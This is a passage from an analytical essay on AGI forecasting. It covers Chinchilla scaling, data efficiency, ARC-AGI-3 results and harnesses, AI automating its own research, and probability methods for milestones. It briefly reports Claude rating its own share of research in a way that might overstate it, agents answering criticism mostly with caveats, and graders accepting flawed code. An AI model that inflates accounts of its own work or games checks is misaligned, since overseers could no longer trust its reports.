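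This use of the formula also extrapolates far beyond its data. The Chinchilla researchers fitted it to just over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. Patel's 5 trillion parameters is about 300 times that, and an infinite number is even further outside the range. The published constants don't reproduce the advice of 20 tokens per parameter very well either. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Chinchilla, they imply that several trillion tokens is best, while the advice gives 1.4 trillion, the amount Chinchilla was trained on. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula did poorly at predicting the loss of larger training runs from smaller ones, and that the errors grew as the gap in computing power widened.

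The formula's most important assumption is that the size term and the data term are simply added, so a bigger model can never change how much there is to learn from a token. The formula also describes one family of training methods on fresh text. A new method could have a different *B* or *b*, and we can't tell from the formula whether anyone will find one. I think the formula is good evidence that making current models bigger won't close the gap, but it provides no evidence about better ways of learning. Patel draws nearly the same conclusion when he says that people seem to be on a different curve altogether.

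### Getting more out of limited text

Researchers have a practical reason to look for methods that learn more from the same amount of text, because developers will increasingly have more computing power than new text to use it on. According to Kim and colleagues, the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples every year.

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new data, after which the gains shrink quickly.

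Kim and colleagues asked what is possible with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens, about Patel's estimate for a person. With ordinary methods, making more passes over the text and using bigger models eventually worsened performance, because the models began to memorize the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The Chinchilla formula doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a larger *N* always helps.

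They then raised weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and discourages memorizing, to about 30 times its usual value. Loss now fell steadily as the models grew, and much faster than Chinchilla predicts, with an exponent of 1.02 instead of 0.34. Extrapolating to infinitely large models, they estimated that ordinary training would need 2.29 times as much data to reach the same loss. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models (ensembling) raised the factor to 5.17. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but they trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the benefit.

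Their largest saving came from further training on mathematics. Eight models, each given 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, did slightly better on average than one model given all 73 billion in the usual way, which Kim and colleagues count as a 17.5-fold saving. If the developer could combine this with the 8.5-fold saving from infinite size, the total saving would be about 150-fold. That figure is optimistic, because the two savings probably overlap.

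*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) got further gains, again from 200 million real tokens, by training on both the original documents and a language model's rephrasings of them. These gains added to those from ensembling. But the rephrasing model had already been pretrained on other text, so the result doesn't show what can be learned from 200 million tokens alone.

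The annual BabyLM competition aims to close the gap in data efficiency between human and machine language learners, according to Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. Entrants in the two standard tracks train a model on at most 100 million or 10 million words. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese for 2026 (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). Models may go through the text up to ten times, but there is no limit on computing power, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out.

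At Patel's rate, a child has encountered 100 million words before the age of nine. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports results for models trained on that many words. The best model picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 55% on basic knowledge of the world, where guessing would also get 50%. On keeping track of where objects were as a story moved them around, it scored 22%, compared with 20% for guessing.

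So at least small models like these seem able to learn grammar from the amount of text a child encounters, but they mostly don't learn about the world from it. A nine-year-old would find both of the other tests easy, but has also spent nine years handling objects. This somewhat supports the view that sensory data explains part of the gap.

### Why a developer can afford the waste

Nobody has closed the gap between AI and human sample efficiency, but AGI may not require it. The argument for this is mainly economic and relies on the same cost sharing that makes periodic retraining affordable.

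To take invented figures, if a training run cost $10 billion and served 10 billion sessions, training would add $1 to the price of each session. A better method that cut the data and the cost a thousandfold would save the customer 99.9 cents per session. Patel imagines a person with a learning disability who had to read every public project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train that person, who would reach old age before finishing, but the same training is a sensible investment for a model.

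The argument works best for common tasks, which make up much of white-collar work. Developers can pay experts to demonstrate these tasks and build environments where models can practice them. Patel takes the laboratories' growing revenue as evidence that this approach is very valuable even without human-level sample efficiency.

Spreading the cost of training over many sessions works less well as tasks get rarer. If it costs $10 million to teach a model a specialty that comes up in only 1,000 sessions a year, the training adds $2,000 to each session over five years. A human specialist might be cheaper. An economy has many rare tasks, and AGI as most people define it has to cover nearly all of them. But a model that generalized well from common tasks to rare ones wouldn't need separate training for each.

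### Attempts that can't be replayed

Patel's stronger reply is that for some skills the data doesn't exist. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs a way to check results. He argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that it also needs tasks a model can "grind", meaning thousands of copies can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Programming is ideal because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a project with one feature missing and see which attempts pass the tests.

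Patel thinks this explains why AI has improved more slowly at computer use than at programming, even though the results, such as whether a parcel was ordered, are often just as easy to check. A developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would notice and block them, so someone has to build a copy of the shop first. He expects AI to become good enough at programming to build such copies itself, at which point computer use should improve quickly.

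A developer who needs a thousand attempts at every task can't get them for some tasks, however much money there is to spend. Nobody can build a copy of an election, for example. There have been only 60 American presidential elections, and no campaign has rerun one to see what a different speech would have done. Patel's other examples are building a company, winning court cases and trading profitably. In each, the model has to act in the real world, the result may take months or years to arrive, and other people respond to what the model does.

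People can't replay elections either. Lyndon Johnson, Patel's example of a politician no training environment could produce, had run in only a handful of elections before he won his Senate seat in 1948. Most of what he knew must have come from smaller, more frequent tasks, such as asking for favors, counting votes and noticing when someone was about to change sides. A model could practice some of these with simulated people. It could also read the history of thousands of campaigns, which Johnson couldn't.

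So the question is whether skills learned on tasks that can be replayed carry over to tasks that can't. The laboratories are betting that they do, as Amodei does in the first part of his case. Patel considers this an open empirical question. He is doubtful, partly because Amodei has said that models may get worse at long contexts when trained on short ones. Patel asks why office tasks should carry over to building a business from nothing if practice on short tasks doesn't carry over to long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and a weakness in handling long inputs isn't necessarily a weakness in judgment.

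If the bet is right, inefficient training wouldn't keep AI out of these fields, and how efficiently a model learns within a session would matter much more. Some fairly direct tests now compare how models and people handle something new to both.

### Atari: human efficiency without AGI

An early result came from EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari video games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) trained it on the equivalent of two hours of play for each of 26 games. Its scores averaged 190% of the human score, with a median of 116%, and it beat the human score on 14 games. DQN, a well-known earlier program, had a similar average and a lower median after 500 times as much play.

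A machine therefore reached roughly human sample efficiency on these games in 2021, but it plainly wasn't AGI. It couldn't talk or read, and it learned each game separately. A forecaster who had listed "learns a video game as fast as a person" as the last barrier would have been badly wrong. The AI Impacts survey's Atari task allowed only a little practice in order to capture something important, but passing such a test once, in one narrow field, is weak evidence of a general ability to learn quickly.

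Patel adds that the answer depends on what one counts, because EfficientZero used little real experience but a lot of computing power. For each step in the real game, it plays through dozens of imagined ones. This seems fair if real experience is the scarce resource, as it is in an election, but it worked because the program could learn an accurate model of the game.

### ARC-AGI-3: fewer actions than people

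ARC-AGI-3 measures the same thing with newer models and a much less familiar task. Each environment is a small game with several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Players aren't told the rules or the goal. They have to find out what the buttons do, work out what counts as winning, and then win.

*ARC-AGI-3* scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI needed, and squaring the result. If the person took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI scores 25%. If it took 100, it scores 1%. Doing better than people brings only a small bonus, and later levels count for more. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, just as EfficientZero could play imagined games without their being counted.

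When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two harnesses differed in what they let the model remember.

- The Standard harness passes on only the notes that the model chooses to write down. Its private reasoning disappears after each action. Every company's models face the same conditions, so this is the score to use for comparing them.
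- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement since July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had officially scored just 7.8%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes ARC Prize's answer that a shared setup keeps the comparison fair. Many reports in September then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as though the change of model explained the whole gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own first report made the same mistake. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with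 its reasoning effort set to none.

I think the adapter score is more relevant to sample efficiency, because people remember their own thoughts between moves and neither harness gives the model extra experience of the game. With the adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it learned to solve the games.

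The fall to 62.7% matters for continual learning, though, because a model learns a new game much less reliably when it loses its reasoning after every move and has to rely on saved notes. The notes evidently kept only part of what Astra had worked out.

Astra was efficient in its use of actions, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on many similar games, as ARC Prize believes developers did for the two earlier versions of the test. If so, Astra's efficiency would reflect an expensively trained skill at learning new puzzles, which is what the laboratories hope to produce.

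*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that a person and a model may need the same number of actions without having learned the same idea. Matching people's efficiency therefore doesn't show that the model would adapt as people would if the rules changed.

ARC Prize includes human-level sample efficiency in its definition of AGI. Astra passed the human baseline on its games, but ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model is AGI. It explains that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

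They are also short enough that people finish most of them within minutes, and every action has a visible effect. By contrast, someone building a company may wait a year to learn whether an early decision was good, and by then the market has changed. Astra's result makes it much more plausible that a wastefully trained model can learn new things quickly once it is in use, but neither Atari nor ARC-AGI-3 tests whether it can do so when feedback is slow and ambiguous.

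## Could AI systems without these abilities help to invent them?

AI systems might themselves invent a better way for models to learn, and this has to happen only once. Models already do a growing share of AI research, although they learn little after release. If they came to do most of it, that research might solve continual learning or sample efficiency fairly quickly, and developers could build the solution into the next model. Continual learning might then delay AGI very little, even if AGI requires it.

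*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they act like a larger research staff, which then builds even better AI systems. To solve continual learning, this loop would only have to last until a person or an AI system found the method.

### Why AI research may suit present models

Much AI research happens entirely on computers. An agent can change a few lines of a training program, run it, read the score and try again. Most of the field's knowledge is in papers, code and logs, which a model can read. Many experiments also give results that a computer can check, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on those experiments.

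Sample efficiency is an especially convenient target because researchers can give every method the same 200 million tokens, as Kim and colleagues did, and compare the losses. In a related experiment, agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model, and the organizers reported that the agents beat the human baseline (listed in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

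Continual learning is harder to score. A short series of tasks is easy to run, but finding out whether an assistant has improved by month six takes either six months or a convincing simulation of that period.

AI has improved quickly at research tasks with checkable answers. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says most recent discoveries made with AI were in areas where people can verify results fairly quickly, such as mathematics. The case for automating research is therefore good where results can be clearly scored, but that may not be true of the search for a new way to learn.

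### Patel's objections

Patel called this route "super implausible" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that a million copies of an automated researcher would have to find an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century, and he doubted that their number would make up for the fact that none of them could learn as well as a child.

Inventors don't always need the ability they are trying to create. The engineers who built Deep Blue couldn't have beaten Kasparov. But Patel's objection is stronger if research itself depends on continual learning. A scientist who spends a year on a problem remembers which approaches failed and develops a feel for what is worth trying. If new algorithms come from that feel, a model that has to pick up the project from its notes every morning might run experiments for years without getting much closer to finding one.

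A reader commenting under the essay answers that models could speed up ordinary research. In the reader's example, continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, but within a few years models write nearly all the code, analyze results well and suggest useful follow-up experiments. The reader thinks the remaining 5 to 15 years of work could then be done in 1 to 3 years. People could still provide much of the judgment.

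That is a fivefold speed-up, which is a lot to ask. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, and the steps have to follow one another. Research as a whole then goes

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, it would need to take over 80% of the work to make research five times as fast. If it were ten times as fast as people, it would need to take over 89%. Any time spent waiting for experiments counts towards the part that AI hasn't sped up.

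This is known as Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck.

Patel's other objection is that the laboratories buy special training in Excel and other office software, which nobody would need to automate a researcher like Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Patel infers that they expect models to stay bad at learning on the job.

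Another possible explanation for the spending is that laboratories need money while they do their research. One start-up founder interviewed for Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said they have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. A company that expected an automated researcher in three years would still want something to sell in the meantime. Its spending on Excel is evidence that it doesn't expect human-like learning within months, but it is little evidence of what the company expects after that.

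Patel accepts that training a skill once and sharing it with every copy of a model makes sense for common tools, but not for skills specific to one workplace. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said this was a textbook problem that developers could easily train a model to solve. Patel argues that it wouldn't be worth building one training pipeline for the way a particular lab prepares its slides, then another for that lab's next small task.

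Building practice environments might be worth the cost if AI did the work. The same reader imagines tens of thousands of copies that notice where they fail, collect data, build practice environments and retrain the shared model without engineers. The copies might still need 1,000 times as much data as a person for each skill, but together they could learn new jobs faster than people do. This is periodic retraining with the engineering automated. It could make a new learning algorithm unnecessary for any task that many copies can attempt, though the reader admits that this excludes winning a war.

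### The "Goodhart singularity"

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) has a different worry, that automated research could meet its own targets and still produce systems that are bad at most jobs. He names this outcome after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. His argument has five steps.

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice, and this includes AI.
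2. AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practice most things.
3. Better sample efficiency can't fix this, because for many tasks no usable data exists at all.
4. Simulations can't fix it either. AI researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand, and some facts, such as what buyers prefer, come to light only when people act in a real market.
5. Models will therefore become skilled in most fields only by working in them.

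Reed stresses that text about a task usually doesn't record anyone doing it. Predicting every word of a president's biography wouldn't teach a model to become president. Programming is an exception, because the code is the work. Even there, he says, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. An isolated group of AI researchers would be worse off, because they would have only the tests and no maintainers to ask.

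This is a good argument against the idea that a company could master every job from inside a data center. But Reed is disputing the rapid arrival of superintelligence in every field, and the argument is weaker against the narrower hope that AI systems could help invent continual learning. An AI that could learn on the job, as a new employee does, wouldn't need the data in advance.

Reed replies that the researchers would never get that far, because they couldn't tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test them on. This seems too pessimistic about laboratories with customers in many fields, whose own research also provides projects that last for months. A laboratory could run a candidate algorithm in its research agents for a month and see whether they stopped repeating mistakes. The resulting algorithm might learn AI research well and other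 jobs badly, which would be a milder version of the problem Reed describes.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements in September 2026 of how much AI does in their own research. All of these figures are self-reported.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were working 3.1 workdays for every workday a person worked. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

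People still intervened often. Over six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and those tasks are shorter than the few-day tasks in the definition. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these measures, and that more computing power may explain some of the increase in experiments.

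Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labor outside the company, in about 400,000 sessions with its programming assistant. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

Anthropic's own index rates tasks on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI. At level 3, AI collaborates with people and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds the problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did not reach level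 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

This is a remarkable rise for six months, but Claude did the rating. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so the ratings might overstate Claude's contribution. The index also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, only who does the work.

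Asking Anthropic's staff about speed hasn't settled the matter either. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way its questions were framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. A large speed-up might be enough to solve continual learning while people still made the main decisions.

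### Two research projects from start to finish

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research questions with no score to improve. They took the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

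The agents did all of the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

They still rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments. In the persona project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for running the model. An AI reviewer repeatedly told them that the papers weren't good enough, and they responded mostly by adding caveats.

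Some of these failures, such as drifting from instructions or sticking with an approach that isn't working, look like poor learning over a long project. Others, such as drawing a broad conclusion from a few failed attempts, look more like poor judgment. Better memory might therefore help with only some of them, and Kirgis's collaborators disagree about the causes.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, but stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. The researchers also don't know how much of the progress at leading laboratories depends on this kind of open-ended research. If most of that progress comes from improving well-defined scores, the agents' strengths matter more than these rejections suggest.

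The AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human authors. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train AI systems to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one.

### How strong is the feedback?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues work out when AI's contributions would keep speeding up research without more staff or computing power. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same level of capability with half the computing power. Better algorithms affect the rate of further improvement by changing how hard the next improvement is to find and by making AI more capable of helping to find it.

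The model measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Research keeps accelerating if

(direct effect) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on research) > 1.

With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the sum is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so each round of improvement speeds up the next by less and the process gradually stops. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and this raises the last value to 1.4, the sum is 0.4 + (0.5 × 1.4) = 1.1 and the process accelerates.

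Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this calculation rough and say the effect has been increasing.

A gain of less than 15% per point could still speed up research usefully. If every point added 9%, a model ten points better would make research about 2.4 times as productive. That is less than a fivefold gain, and some of it would be offset as the easy problems were solved and harder ones remained, but it could still bring a solution years closer.

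A temporary speed-up might also miss the research that matters. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some parts of model training until the other parts limit further progress. For example, if two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, AI could at most halve the total by improving only one of them. They think AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures. Inventing a new way of learning seems more like designing a new architecture.

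The computing power needed for experiments is another limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. More AI researchers would have to share that computing power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) says that current evaluations measure parts of the feedback loop but don't show how much a gain in AI's research ability speeds up later AI development.

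### What would change researchers' minds?

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas but that picking out the good ones would be difficult. The agents' performance in the two NeurIPS projects fits both views. The researchers at leading laboratories mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while the academics more often saw major obstacles.

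Participants most often said that coding ability would change their minds, but some named harder milestones. By autumn 2026, there was partial evidence on several of these.

| Milestone that a participant named | Evidence by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Completing tasks that take a person 40 hours | METR measured "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of its tests |
| Training a model with 7 billion weights almost without human help | OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, saving researchers weeks |
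| Judging research ideas well in an unfamiliar field | AI reviewers found many of the flaws in two weak papers, but had no strong paper to judge |
| Proposing a new approach to post-training and showing that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights | Agents failed to answer either of the open-ended questions in Kirgis and colleagues' test |

The last milestone comes closest to inventing continual learning. The PhD student who suggested it doubted that the language models of 2025 could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognize such an idea before it has worked. An automated researcher looking for a new learning method would have the same difficulty. It might have to test many unpromising ideas at large scale, and it would need to know when to continue despite a disappointing first result.

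## How should an unsolved milestone change a forecast of AGI?

A forecaster doesn't have to settle whether AGI requires continual learning before making a forecast. It is enough to put a probability on the requirement and allow for both answers. Let *q* be the chance that the first AGI can't arrive without continual learning. Then

P(AGI by a date) = *q* × P(continual learning solved and everything else ready) + (1 − *q*) × P(everything else ready).

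To build AGI by a given date, researchers must solve every problem it requires by then, including continual learning if that is one of them.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that everything else AGI needs will be ready by some date and an independent 50% chance that researchers will have solved continual learning by then. The chance of AGI by that date is then 20% if it requires continual learning and 40% if it doesn't. If the probability that AGI requires continual learning is *q* = 0.5, the forecast is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%.

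The formula is easier to use in another form. Let *c* be the chance that researchers have solved continual learning, given that everything else is ready. Then

P(AGI by a date) = P(everything else ready) × (1 − *q* × (1 − *c*)).

The unsolved milestone therefore cuts the forecast by a fraction *q* × (1 − *c*), which is 25% in the example. A milestone should change a forecast only slightly if it is very hard but probably unnecessary, or necessary but probably easy.

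Forecasters can easily go wrong by changing the meaning of "continual learning" partway through. In a strict sense, it might mean that the model's weights change on the job as fast as a person learns. Someone might give this *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.3, which lowers the 40% to about 32%. In a loose sense, it might mean only that the assistant is better in month six, by whatever method. The same person might then choose *q* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8, which gives about 33%. But combining the loose *q* with the strict *c* gives about 15%. Much of the pessimism about continual learning may come from mixing the two senses this way, since people argue that workers must learn somehow and then point out how hard it is to update weights safely.

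Hou and colleagues distinguish the two reasonably well. They accept that continual learning is a primary bottleneck, but they also accept that a system built from a model, memory, skills and tools might come close to it. They decline to give a date.

A forecaster can also count the same obstacle twice. If the 40% came from asking experts when AGI will arrive, they have probably already allowed for the lack of continual learning, and applying the formula would count it again.

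### When progress is linked

Progress on continual learning probably isn't independent of progress on the other requirements for AGI. Both draw on the same money and computing power, and AI that met every other requirement could help with research on continual learning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers the possibility that large neural networks trained by present methods can't reach AGI, and notes that systems short of AGI may still speed up the search for an alternative.

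Suppose that continual learning is 80% likely to be solved once the rest is ready. The chance that both are solved rises to 32%, and the forecast is 0.5 × 32% + 0.5 × 40% = 36%. Kokotajlo's reply to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site implies an even closer link. He expects that once AI has fully automated AI research, advances that feel like they belong in 2032 will come later the same year. If *c*, the chance that continual learning is solved once the rest is ready, is close to 1, then whether AGI requires continual learning hardly affects the forecast. The evidence on automated research doesn't yet justify a value that high.

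Slower growth in computing power would also delay continual learning and the other missing abilities together. Patel argues that the computing power used to train leading models can't keep growing at its recent pace beyond this decade, so he expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall after 2030.

Linked progress makes continual learning less of an obstacle to AGI but a better indicator of whether AGI will arrive by the date. The table shows how the forecast would change if the forecaster learned whether researchers would solve continual learning by then, with the overall chance of a solution held at 50% and *q* at 0.5.

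| | Independent | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without this information | 30% | 36% |
| Forecast if there will be a solution | 40% | 64% |
| Forecast if there won't be | 20% | 8% |

In the linked case, researchers find a solution in 50 of 100 cases, and everything else is ready in 32 of those 50, or 64%. Everything else is ready in only 8 of the 50 cases without a solution. Because *q* is 0.5, half of those 8 count as AGI, which is 4 of the 50, or 8%.

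Even with *q* = 0, the linked forecast would be 64% if the milestone is solved and 16% if it isn't. So a forecaster can have good reason to watch a milestone without believing that AGI requires it.

### Long lists and small numbers

The same reasoning applies to longer lists, where mistakes have larger effects. Suppose AGI requires five abilities and each has a 70% chance of arriving by some date. If they are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17%. If they will arrive together or not at all, because one discovery would deliver them all, the chance is 70%. If the first has a 70% chance and each of the others is 90% likely once the earlier ones have arrived, the chance is 46%.

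Multiplying probabilities gives the chance that five milestones will all be met, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier milestones have been met. People go wrong when they multiply the chances each milestone would have by itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* discusses a 2015 forecast in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives an overall chance below 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his original picture of Trump, without adjusting it to how he would see Trump after watching him win until March. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should make this adjustment find it hard to make it large enough.

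*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names six problems that researchers must solve to build AGI: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Solving some of these would help with others, so it would be a mistake to give each a 70% chance of being solved and multiply to get a 12% chance for all six. If researchers had already built a system that learns from little data and keeps what it learns, it would probably generalize better than today's models, and it could become more reliable by remembering its mistakes. Generalization and reliability should then look much easier to solve than they do today.

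People are also reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of ten steps and never goes above 80% for any of them gets at most 11%, even if several of the steps are nearly certain.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which optimists can make. When any one of many routes would be enough, giving each a moderate probability makes success look almost certain. Suppose someone lists four substitutes for continual learning: periodic retraining, long context, saved notes and a separate adapter for each customer. If each has an independent 30% chance of being good enough, there is a 76% chance that at least one is, so *q* is only 24%. But all four might fail for the same reason, perhaps because nobody records most of what experienced workers know. In that case *q* could be as high as 70%.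 With the first example's other inputs, the forecast is 35% if *q* is 24% and 26% if *q* is 70%.

### How a forecast reached 0.4%

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They estimated the chance of AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They gave a 60% chance to suitable algorithms, 40% to a way of training AI fast enough, 16% to running it for less than $25 an hour, and 46% to a large enough expansion of chips and power. Those four multiply to 1.8%. Further factors for cheap robots and for avoiding disruptions such as wars, pandemics and depressions lower the estimate to 0.4%.

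They knew that multiplying probabilities can mislead. Sanders argues in defence that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The 46% for chips and power, for example, is the probability if AGI already exists and is cheap to run, which would give people a strong reason to build factories. Their unconditional figure would be much lower.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that this doesn't solve the problem, because many of the items aren't steps. A war would make AGI harder to build, but people might build it anyway. Very good algorithms could make up for expensive chips. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities will be above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That gives 1/2 to the fifth power, or about 3%, instead of the correct 50%, because it leaves out the cases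 in which a high value makes up for a low one.

Sanders answered that they had estimated the chance of a war delaying AGI past 2043, not the chance of a war. That is a fair correction, but another reader, whom Sanders quotes, raised a further problem. If the technical steps are as unlikely as the two of them think, then in the rare worlds where the steps are completed before 2043, they are probably completed only just before it, leaving little time for anything to go wrong afterwards. Sanders drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that even a short delay would push such a late success past the deadline.

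Which of them is right depends on what the earlier probabilities already include. If the 60% for algorithms is the chance of having them by 2043 with the risk of war already included, then multiplying by the chance of avoiding a war counts some wars twice. If the 60% assumes a peaceful world, Sanders's extra factor makes sense. Christiano suspected that it did assume peace. He pointed out that the extra factors are then adjustments rather than steps, and that the list should also include things that might speed AI up.

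The defence that the probabilities are conditional works for chips and power, but it doesn't account for strength in one factor making up for weakness in another. Correcting for that wouldn't necessarily produce a high forecast. If AGI really required the condition on running costs to be met, its 16% probability alone would limit the total to 16%. The forecast's target is also much stricter than AGI for cognitive work, and Sanders said they would have given higher odds for AI that was only as smart as people.

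Sanders also saw slow learning from the real world as a serious obstacle, because self-driving cars had learned more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment. Christiano agreed that AI learns much more slowly than people, but expected it to transform the economy well before it caught up. In terms of the formula, he gave human-level sample efficiency a low *q*. They agreed that they probably differed most over how fast AI would improve itself, which is a disagreement about how closely progress is linked.

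### What forecasters seem to believe about *q*

Most published forecasts of continual learning give a date, but few give a value for *q*. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) is the most explicit because it uses the definition of AGI that Khoja co-wrote with Hendrycks and colleagues.

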